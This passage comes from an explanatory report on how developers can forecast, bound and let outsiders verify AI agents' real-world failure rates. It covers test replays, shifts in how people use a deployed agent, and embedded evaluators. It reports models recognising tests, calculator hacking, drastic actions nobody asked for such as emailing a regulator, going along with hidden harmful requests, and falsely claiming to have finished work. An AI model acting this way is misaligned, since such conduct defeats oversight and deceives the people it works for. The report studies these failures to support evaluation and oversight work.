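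A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. Sonnet 5 also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic again found only modest effects on behaviour, but considers the trend worth watching closely.

A modest average effect can still matter when the measured failure rate is close to zero. Suppose an agent commits no breach in 1,000 test runs but recognises 950 of them as tests. If recognition could have prevented a breach, only the other 50 runs are good evidence about real use. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 6%. Even the 6% bound assumes that those 50 runs were as tempting as the rest, but the agent may not have recognised them as tests because they contained no obvious opportunity for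 harm. This is also why Apollo Research concluded little from GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour.

### Comparing predicted and real failure rates

Neither the classifier nor the model's suspicion shows how far the predicted failure rate is from the real one. After release, the developer can measure that error directly and divide it into two parts. Let s(X, D) be the failure rate when model X answers prefixes from D in the test environment, and r(X, D) the rate in the real product. If X is the new model and Y the old one, then

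forecast ÷ real rate = traffic ratio × environment ratio

traffic ratio = s(X, D_Y) ÷ s(X, D_X)

environment ratio = s(X, D_X) ÷ r(X, D_X).

The traffic ratio isolates the effect of using the old model's prefixes. The environment ratio is the earlier check on the replay, in which a released model answers its own users' prefixes again. Suppose the office developer forecasts a failure rate of 0.30%, and the real rate after release is 0.54%. The developer then replays the new agent's own customer requests and measures a rate of 0.36%. The traffic ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.36 = 0.83, and the environment ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.54 = 0.67. The replayed rate is a third lower than the real one, and using the older requests lowers the forecast by a further sixth.

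Williams and colleagues made these comparisons for GPT-5.4 and found that the environment caused most of the error in the least accurate forecasts. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5×. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by 21×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in that case.

This is encouraging for developers, who can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict what customers will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their replay generated responses through a different software pipeline from production, and they say they have since fixed this. But the result comes from one release, and the old and new models were similar.

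The total error alone can mislead, because its two parts can cancel. If the replay misses half the failures but the old requests are twice as likely to cause them, the forecast will be right. A developer who then fixes only the environment will make the next forecast worse. All these rates also depend on the same grader, so any kind of failure the grader never recognises will be missing from both the forecast and the "real" rate.

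It also matters which weeks the prefixes come from. In data from the three earlier GPT-5 models, the rate of a typical failure varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though for the failures that varied most, the difference between models was larger. Changes to the system prompt during each deployment may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent prefixes might have improved their forecasts. Because failure rates vary within a deployment, a forecast can also look good or bad depending on which week of real use the developer compares it with.

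### Why an unrecognised test can still miss important situations

A test can give the wrong failure rate for deployment even when the model can't recognise it as a test. In OpenAI's replays, the detector labelled GPT-5.2's replayed and real conversations as tests about equally often, yet the same replay method badly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. These two results concern different models.

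A model can recognise a test from the simulated environment or from the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the two by summarising tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code and running them again in a simulation. The tested models could barely tell these runs from the originals, and the most accurate, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models still recognised tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were higher than in the institute's ordinary work.

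Removing the sabotage scenarios would make this test set harder to recognise, but it would then no longer test for sabotage. Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still be valid when its tasks are recognisable. If customers give the agent the same high-stakes tasks in the same proportions, the agent will be just as suspicious in real use, and its behaviour in the test will still be representative. This argument fails when the most important tasks are ones that customers don't yet give the agent.

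Greater realism also changes which failures appear in a test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, GPT-5.5's failures in the ordinary simulations were mostly drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic versions usually gave the model someone to contact, and it raised its concerns with that person instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more in the realistic versions, where it went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. A developer who used only the realistic tests would have missed GPT-5.5's drastic actions, which could still occur if a customer's agent had nobody to contact.

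LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa (2026), is designed to make a chosen test realistic by replaying the record of an agent's real work and adding a test prompt at the end. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes the resulting tests as approaching the realism of real user conversations. But because the evaluator still chooses the added prompt, the failure rate measures how the agent responds to that prompt, not how often real work leads to such a situation.

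The office developer therefore also needs to list the situations that worry it most and count how many test tasks contain each one. Suppose the agent could reach an administrator's password in only 6 of the 4,000 tasks, and left it alone each time. An agent that misused such passwords 39% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all six. None of the realism checks would reveal this weakness, because 6 in 4,000 may be how often the situation arises in real use. To learn how the agent handles exposed passwords, the developer has to add many more cases, for example from incidents, and report their failure rate separately from the rate for ordinary work.

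## Allowing for use that changes once the model is deployed

Exposed passwords came up in only 6 of the office developer's 4,000 tasks, but they could come up more often with a better agent. A customer who sees the new version handle expense reports well may next ask it to reorganise the company's accounts, a job that needs administrator rights. Deployment-induced shift is distribution shift caused by people's responses to the deployed model. Users give a better agent harder tasks and more freedom, attackers search for tricks that still work, and developers change the agent's prompts, tools and safeguards.

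### How users, attackers and developers respond

The most detailed evidence on users comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They still supervised the agent, but had moved from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong.

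Growing trust may explain only part of this. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may just have changed a setting they disliked. People who never came to trust the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the figure for those who remained.

The longest turns also grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. A random sample of 4,000 turns would contain only about four from the top 0.1%, so a test can easily miss such a change. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people gave the agent more freedom gradually and not just when a better model came out. It partly reversed after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that an influx of new users is one reason.

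The work also changed. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%. A mistake in operating software can take down a live service, so the shift matters for safety even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

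There is much less evidence about how attackers adapt to a new agent, because most tests reuse attacks developed against older ones. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with a new safeguard switched on. But the attacks were found by searching for weaknesses in the older Claude Opus 4.7. The result is therefore good evidence that the new models resist those attacks, but weak evidence about what attackers will find after a few months of working on them. The jailbreak study by Piet and colleagues has the same limitation, since it assumes that attackers don't adapt.

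The new safeguard, auto mode, is an example of a change by the developer. From 14 August, Anthropic stopped requiring users to approve each action in new Claude Code sessions on several plans, unless they had chosen their own default. A classifier now checks every tool call and blocks those it labels dangerous. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% caught it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

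On these figures, the share of dangerous commands that get through falls from 86% to 11%. The agent would have to propose nearly eight times as many of them to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, but auto mode also lets the agent work longer without interruption, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Either way, a failure rate measured in July with manual approval no longer applies to the default product.

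### Risk on the old model's tasks and on the new model's

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. In its opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default, so it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that results from deploying it, while its decoupled risk is its average loss on the data that results from deploying a different model.

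Let X be the new agent and Y the old one, and count each failure as a loss of 1. A deployment simulation (X→Y) estimates the decoupled risk, r(X, D_Y), which is the new agent's failure rate on the use seen while the old agent was deployed. Claims about what happens to customers concern the performative risk, r(X, D_X), which is the new agent's failure rate on the use that follows its own deployment. A larger replay gives a more precise estimate of r(X, D_Y) but does not reduce the difference between the two risks.

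A new model can be at least as good as the old one at every kind of request and still have a lower success rate after deployment, if its users start asking for harder things. In an example from *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026), both models write usable routine emails 90% of the time, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the old one on 30%. Users who receive an excellent reply ask for a difficult email next, and the new model writes far more excellent replies. In the second round, it therefore gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the old model gets 10 difficult and 80 routine. The new model succeeds on 72.2% of its requests in that round, and the old one on 83.3%.

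Li calls the difference between two models on the same prompts the common-distribution effect, and the difference when each model has its own users the induced-distribution effect. A live experiment that assigns users to models at random measures the induced-distribution effect, which can make a bad model look better than it is. For example, if an office agent asked so many needless questions that customers stopped giving it long tasks, it would fail less often without behaving better on any task.

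Perdomo and colleagues limit how far apart the two risks can be by assuming that similar models bring about similar data. They call the response ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

W(D_X, D_Y) ≤ ε × ‖θ_X − θ_Y‖.

Here ‖θ_X − θ_Y‖ is the distance between the models' parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that situations in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Suppose also that the new agent's failure probability changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. Then

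|r(X, D_X) − r(X, D_Y)| ≤ L × ε × ‖θ_X − θ_Y‖.

A developer of language models can't put reliable numbers on the right-hand side. Estimating ε would take many deployments in which only the model changed, and a developer has only a handful of releases, each of which changes several things. L could be very large, since removing the word "restricted" from a folder's name might turn an agent that always stops into one that never does. The distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how differently two models behave, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and two models with different architectures have no parameters in common. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the last problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, but a developer would still have to know which differences in behaviour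 users respond to.

A cruder bound needs no constants. A failure probability lies between 0 and 1, so if the new agent changes 5% of the tasks, this can change the failure rate by at most 5 percentage points. That bound is too loose to support a developer's claim that the failure rate is at most 1%.

### Separating the model's effect from ordinary change

Use also changes for reasons unrelated to a new model, such as the season or the arrival of new customers. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this using chats from April 2023 to May 2024 in the public WildChat collection. They fine-tuned 81 small models, each on prompts from one period, user group or place, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of a model whose training data matched the test.

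The matched model won 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the difference was between user groups. New kinds of customers may therefore matter more than the passage of time. But a model that gives worse answers doesn't necessarily act harmfully, and larger models with broader training may cope better. Some of the change over time may also not be "ordinary", because WildChat's users were talking to several OpenAI models and may have been responding to them.

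In the ChatGPT data from Williams and colleagues, failure rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between models, but the largest changes came with a new model. A developer who sees a failure rate rise by a third after a release therefore has little reason to attribute the increase to the new model, but if the rate rises fivefold, the new model is probably part of the cause.

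System-prompt updates may explain some of the variation within deployments, and chance adds to it when failures are rare. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations from fourteen weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a failure with a rate of 5.6 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average.

One remedy is to replay only the most recent prefixes, which also pick up gradual trends such as the growth in Claude Code's longest runs. But this makes the sample smaller and less varied. Using the last two weeks instead of the last twelve leaves a sixth of the data, which makes the confidence interval about 2.4 times as wide, and the two weeks may fall in an unusual season. The remedy is also incomplete, because even yesterday's prefixes come from people who were using the old agent.

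### A failure rate that rises although no task type gets worse

A developer can allow for the way a new agent changes how people use it by calculating the failure rate for a different mix of tasks. Suppose the office developer sorts tasks by length and by whether the customer is available to answer questions. Availability matters because an agent with nobody to ask about a locked folder is more likely to look for a way around it.

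| Task type | Old agent's failure rate | New agent's failure rate | Share before release | Share six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.20% | 0.15% | 80% | 50% |
| Long, customer available | 0.80% | 0.60% | 15% | 25% |
| Long, agent left alone | 4.00% | 3.00% | 5% | 25% |

The new agent fails a quarter less often in every type of task. On the old mix, its failure rate is 0.8 × 0.15% + 0.15 × 0.6% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.36%, compared with 0.48% for the old agent, so a replay would forecast an improvement. On the new mix, its rate is 0.5 × 0.15% + 0.25 × 0.6% + 0.25 × 3% = 0.975%, about twice the old agent's rate on the old mix. If the share of long tasks without a customer reached 26%, the new agent would exceed its 1% ceiling.

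According to Li, a replay and a live experiment must favour the same model if the improvement on the same prompts is large relative to the shift in use and to the unevenness of the new model's performance. For this table, the improvement has to exceed the share of tasks that change type multiplied by the gap between the new agent's highest and lowest failure rates. The improvement is 0.12 percentage points and the gap is 2.85. The replay is therefore certain to favour the right agent only if no more than about 4% of tasks change type, but 30% do in the example.

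The new mix of tasks also changes the share of failures that safety training prevents. Suppose that without this training the new agent would fail on 0.6%, 2% and 5% of tasks of the three types. The training then prevents 65% of failures on the old mix but only 52% on the new one, because it works least well on the tasks that become more common. To measure this, the developer has to run the agent with and without the training on the tasks that customers bring to the released agent. If each version attracted its own users, the comparison would mix the effect of the training with the effect of different tasks.

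Nobody knows the last column of the table before release, so the developer has to choose scenarios and publish a result for each. The Claude Code figures suggest what size of change is plausible. Over about half a year, the share of sessions spent operating software grew by half, and the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled. The fivefold rise in the example is larger than either. But even if the share of long tasks without a customer only doubled to 10%, and the other types shrank in proportion, the new agent's failure rate would be 0.50%, slightly above the old agent's.

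Reweighting also increases uncertainty. A random test of 4,000 tasks would include about 200 of the riskiest type, with perhaps 6 failures. The 95% interval for that type's failure rate runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, so the overall rate on the new mix could be from 0.5% to 1.8%, even if the rates for the other two types were known exactly. Testing 2,000 tasks of the riskiest type would narrow the overall range to about 0.8% to 1.2%, but it would be slow, because these tasks take the longest to rebuild and run.

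The calculation assumes that tasks of one type stay equally difficult. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) similarly assumes that groups of users stay the same while their shares change with the model's accuracy for each group. Real tasks probably also change within each type. In the Claude Code data, the estimated market value of a typical task rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. If more valuable tasks are also harder or involve wider access, failure rates from last year's tasks will underestimate current ones, even with the right weights.

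### Releasing in stages and measuring again

The developer can observe the new mix of uses directly by first releasing the new agent to, say, a random 10% of companies and leaving the others on the old version. If the old agent's failure rate also rises over the following weeks, that much of the new agent's increase is ordinary drift. Assigning each company to a single version keeps colleagues from passing on habits they learned from the other version.

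When to measure depends on how fast people respond. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model brings about the same data whenever it is deployed. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption and let the data depend on earlier models too. In one of their examples, a fixed share δ of the remaining gap closes in each round:

new distribution = (1 − δ) × previous distribution + δ × D(θ).

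After t rounds, a share (1 − δ)ᵗ of the old distribution remains. Suppose δ is 0.2 per week and the office agent's failure rate is moving from 0.36% towards 0.975%. After three weeks, about half of the change has happened and the developer measures 0.66%, well below the ceiling. After ten weeks, the rate is 0.91%.

OpenAI's data for GPT-5.4 covered the second and third weeks after release, so they can't show how users behaved after several months with the model. The small effect of old prefixes in that study is therefore evidence only about users' early response.

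In another example from Brown and colleagues, some groups are still responding to a model from several rounds ago. A company that reviews its agent's permissions once a year would belong to such a group, and a trial of a few weeks would miss its response. Attackers may also ignore an agent that only a tenth of customers use, so a staged release provides better evidence of how users will respond than of how attackers will.

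Staged release has other drawbacks. The early customers bear the risk, and the rest wait for a better agent. Each measurement also needs many graded tasks, about 8,600 to estimate a rate of 0.9% to within 0.2 percentage points, and more if tasks from the same company resemble one another.

If the developer patches the agent between stages, customers and attackers start responding to the patched version. Perdomo and colleagues studied developers who keep retraining on data from the latest deployment. Under strong assumptions, retraining converges to a stable model, which further retraining would not change, but in one of their examples it alternates between two models forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability however the data change in response to the model. But a stable model is only the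 best available for the data that result from deploying it, and it may still fail too often on those data.

### Putting an expiry date on the claim

The office developer's original claim covers August and September 2026. A customer who reads the result the following spring will probably assume it still applies, so the developer should say how long anyone can rely on it.

The developer could use the reweighting example to choose a date. Suppose long tasks without a customer had grown from 5% to 11% of all tasks by the end of September, or about 3 percentage points a month. At that pace they would reach 20% at the end of December and pass 26%, the share at which the agent exceeds its ceiling, around the end of February. The developer could then add the following terms.

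> This result expires at the end of 31 December 2026, or sooner if we change the agent's default permissions or safeguards, connect it to a new kind of system, or confirm an attack technique that the test did not include. It also expires if long tasks without a customer available exceed 20% of all tasks in any week.

The conditions matter because a date only allows for gradual change. A new default can change a large share of sessions overnight, as auto mode did, and an attacker can find a new technique at any time. The developer can easily monitor the weekly share of long tasks from usage logs, without grading any trajectories.

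If a reported failure rate expires after a short period, the developer has to retest often, and each retest needs new tasks if the training team has read the failures from the last one. With a longer period, customers may rely on a rate that no longer applies to their work. Once the rate expires, the developer has to measure again before repeating it, though expiry doesn't mean the agent has become unsafe.

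## Making the result checkable by others

The office developer's result expires on 31 December 2026, and until then customers have to trust the developer's own report of it. The 4,000 tasks are good evidence because they are private and recent, but their privacy also prevents anyone outside the company from checking the count. Publishing them would spoil them as a test of the next agent. Outsiders can instead use public data, or verify parts of the private test without making it public.

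### Forecasts from public chats

Williams and colleagues measured how much accuracy an outsider loses by replaying public conversations. They used WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their anonymised chats released. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final responses to 100,000 of these conversations. The researchers compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

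Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two OpenAI models would do better in 63.9% of cases, versus 50% for guessing. An outsider can therefore use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but would pick the wrong model more than a third of the time.

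*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added o3 and GPT-5 to the comparison and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat and in real use, so outsiders might have found that failure without private data.

Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents than for the other kinds. The six include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. The figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six. An error factor is never below 1, so errors 37 times larger would average at least 37× for the six and at least 28× for all eight. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, with a few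 extreme misses producing most of the 37. Errors for the six were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for small counts. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are much rarer than in Codex, so forecasts from public chats may be even less accurate for agents.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Both studies repeated the grading for misalignment with the reasoning hidden.

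| Average error for misalignment | Grader sees the reasoning | Reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, three models | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| Sheahan and Carroll, five models | 3.6× | 4.0× |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences between the two studies to their additional models. If the results are simple averages over models, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 would have to be more than 5× to explain the whole difference. The lists of failures also differ slightly, because only Williams and colleagues include evaluation awareness.

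Hiding the reasoning had a modest effect on average, and in the three-model study that effect could be due to chance (p = 0.115). But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader that can't see a model's doubts has trouble telling that the model hid them. Hiding the reasoning matters less for the office developer's claim, because the tool calls show whether the agent opened a forbidden mailbox.

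### Comparing companies, and the agreement with Petri

Companies can't share private conversations, so public chats are also useful for comparing their models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the auditing tool that tries to provoke serious failures in simulated conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

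Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that extends to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, in which case the agreement is little evidence about high-stakes failures. They don't know which is right. Both tests also show a similar trend over time, and any two tests on which newer models do better would rank the models similarly.

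The second explanation is safer to assume when judging a claim about agents. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The judge may also favour OpenAI's own models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets of long tasks that involve tools, checked against private use as they did with WildChat. Existing collections have only part of what a test needs. SWE-rebench uses real code but tests skill rather than safety, and LLMail-Inject has human-written attacks, but on a simulated assistant. EvalDetectBench has 333 real trajectories. Even if an outsider could replay all of them and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.9%, and it would apply only to that kind of work.

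### Verifying a set that stays private

A developer can let outsiders check some parts of a private test and not others.

| Method | What outsiders can confirm | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered forecast | The developer made the prediction by a certain date | It hadn't seen the outcomes, and it counted them correctly |
| Published hashes | The tasks and labels haven't changed since a certain date | The tasks are real, randomly chosen and absent from training |
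| Set sealed with a third party | The developer didn't choose the tasks or see them before the test | The tasks resemble customers' work |
| Evaluator inside the company | Whatever the evaluator had access to | The company withheld nothing important |
| Synthetic counterparts | The published failure rate on the synthetic cases | The private cases would give a similar rate |

The public registration for GPT-5.4, for example, is how readers can tell which of OpenAI's forecasts came after the release.

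A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string. On 15 July, the office developer could publish the hash of the frozen agent's files. At the end of September, it could publish one hash for each test task before running the agent, and later one for each trajectory and its label. It should add a long random number to each file before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short file and confirm the guess by hashing it.

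An auditor can then choose tasks at random and read them on the developer's premises, using the hashes to confirm that they are the original files. If the developer had labelled 40 failures as successes, or 1% of the 4,000 tasks, the auditor would need to read about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The auditor can't tell from the hashes where the tasks came from. A developer could also publish hashes for five test sets and reveal only the one with the best results, so outsiders need to check what happened to every set the developer registered.

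With a sealed set, a third party collects the tasks and keeps them from the developer. The tasks can come from the third party's own work, much as the UK AI Security Institute based a test on its own use of Claude Code. But if the third party runs the tasks through the developer's ordinary service, they may end up in the developer's logs. To prevent this, the third party needs a contract that forbids the developer to keep the tasks, or a copy of the model on computers the developer can't monitor.

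Synthetic counterparts of the real cases are the easiest to share. An auditor inside the company can run the agent on both sets and publish how much the failure rates differ.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. According to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

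Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The table compares three of these arrangements, drawing on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

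| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Limited access across training, evaluations and internal use | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
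| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | Public reports, including the limits of the work | Editorial control, but redactions and no results on internal-only models |

The exclusion of customer data is the most important limit for tests built from real use. METR can't read a test set made from the tasks of Anthropic's customers, even if it can read the training data. It could still check for leaks by writing a program that searches the training data for near-copies of each task and reports only how many it finds, but Anthropic's staff would have to run it on the customers' records.

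The access OpenAI gives assessors can include training and evaluation data, according to the company's post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Someone with both could look for leaks directly. But testing a transfer claim is not the stated aim of any of the four announced assessments. The closest is Transluce's review of the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

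Critics say the programme falls short of the September pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that conversations with staff are restricted. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

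This restriction could hide one kind of leak. If someone wrote training scenarios after reading the test failures, colleagues may know, but the training data won't show it. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

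Evaluators also need enough time to read the evidence. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had too much material to get through in its six days on site, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, who wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

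Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) describes an open letter in which evaluators argue against such commercial ties. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

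An evaluator's report should separate what readers can verify from what they can't. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to indicate which conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Transluce plans to publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its findings.

### Why a repeated test may give a different result

An evaluator with full access may still be unable to repeat a test a year later, because the developer may have retired the agent or a model used as the grader or tool simulator. Storing secured copies of all three avoids this, but outsiders can't keep copies of a commercial model.

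Graders also change while the tested model stays the same. Williams and colleagues had to use recalculated GPT-5 scores on Challenging Prompts because OpenAI had changed its graders since the original system card. If the developer has saved the trajectories, it can regrade them without rerunning the agent. Suppose the old grader flagged 40 of the office agent's 4,000 tasks and a stricter new one flags 60 of the same trajectories. If the new grader flags 50 of the next version's trajectories, the published count rises from 40 to 50, even though the new grader flagged 60 for the old version.

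The staff directory and other live services may also have changed, and customers may delete their data. If they delete 300 of the 4,000 tasks, including 6 of the 24 in which the agent failed, the failure rate falls from 0.60% to 0.49% even though the agent hasn't changed. The developer should therefore compare a repeat of the test with the original labels for the 3,700 remaining tasks, if it is allowed to keep those labels, rather than with the original 0.60%.

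### How repeated use wears out a test set

Each score that helps the developer choose between versions, as with the ten checkpoints, wears out a private set a little more. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has less than a 1% chance of failing in 25 or fewer of the 4,000 tasks, the result that would support the office developer's claim. If the developer tests 20 versions that are all this unsafe, the chance that at least one gets it is about 14%. With 100 versions, it is about half. (This assumes that the versions' results are independent. Similar versions tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes a lucky result less likely.)

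A test set becomes less reliable as a developer repeatedly runs an agent on it and adjusts the agent to the results. A third party that holds the set can slow this by limiting the number of runs and telling the developer only whether the agent passed. Readers can judge how much reliability the set has lost from a log of every run, including those on versions the developer abandoned.

Rotation replaces used tasks with fresh ones, but makes results harder to compare. Suppose version 2.1 fails in 24 of 4,000 tasks and version 2.2 fails in 32 of 4,000 new ones. The failure rate appears to have risen by a third, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 2.3, and the new tasks may be harder. Running version 2.1 on the new tasks too would show whether they are harder, but would take another 4,000 runs. The developer could instead include some old tasks in each new set, which takes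 fewer runs, but repeated use has made those tasks a less reliable test.

After replacing a set of tasks, the developer can publish the old ones if customers consent, or rewritten versions if they don't. Outsiders can then check the old result, though only after a delay, and the next test doesn't use tasks that models may have trained on.

### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
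| Claim | Agent version, behaviour, population, period, comparison model, and the result that would refute it |
| Dates | Last change to each training stage, the system prompt and the safeguards; the rule for dating cases |
| Test cases | Their sources, how many the developer drew, how many it left out, and why |
| Separation | Who saw the cases or failures before the freeze; results of any search for near-copies in the training data |
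| Privacy | Whose data is missing; what filtering or rewriting changed, and its effect on the failure rate |
| Environment | Which tool results were real, recorded or simulated; where each replay began |
| Grader | Version, instructions, false alarms and missed failures; whether it saw the reasoning or also gave training rewards |
| Result | Numbers of failures and cases for each type of task, with and without the safety training; intervals that allow for related cases |
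| Realism | How often the model recognises the test, compared with real use; past forecasts beside the real rates |
| Previous use | Every run on this set, including runs of abandoned versions |
| Corrections | Every change made after seeing outcomes, with the original figures |
| Outside checks | Who checked what, who paid, and what the developer refused or redacted |
| Expiry | The date and the events that end the claim |
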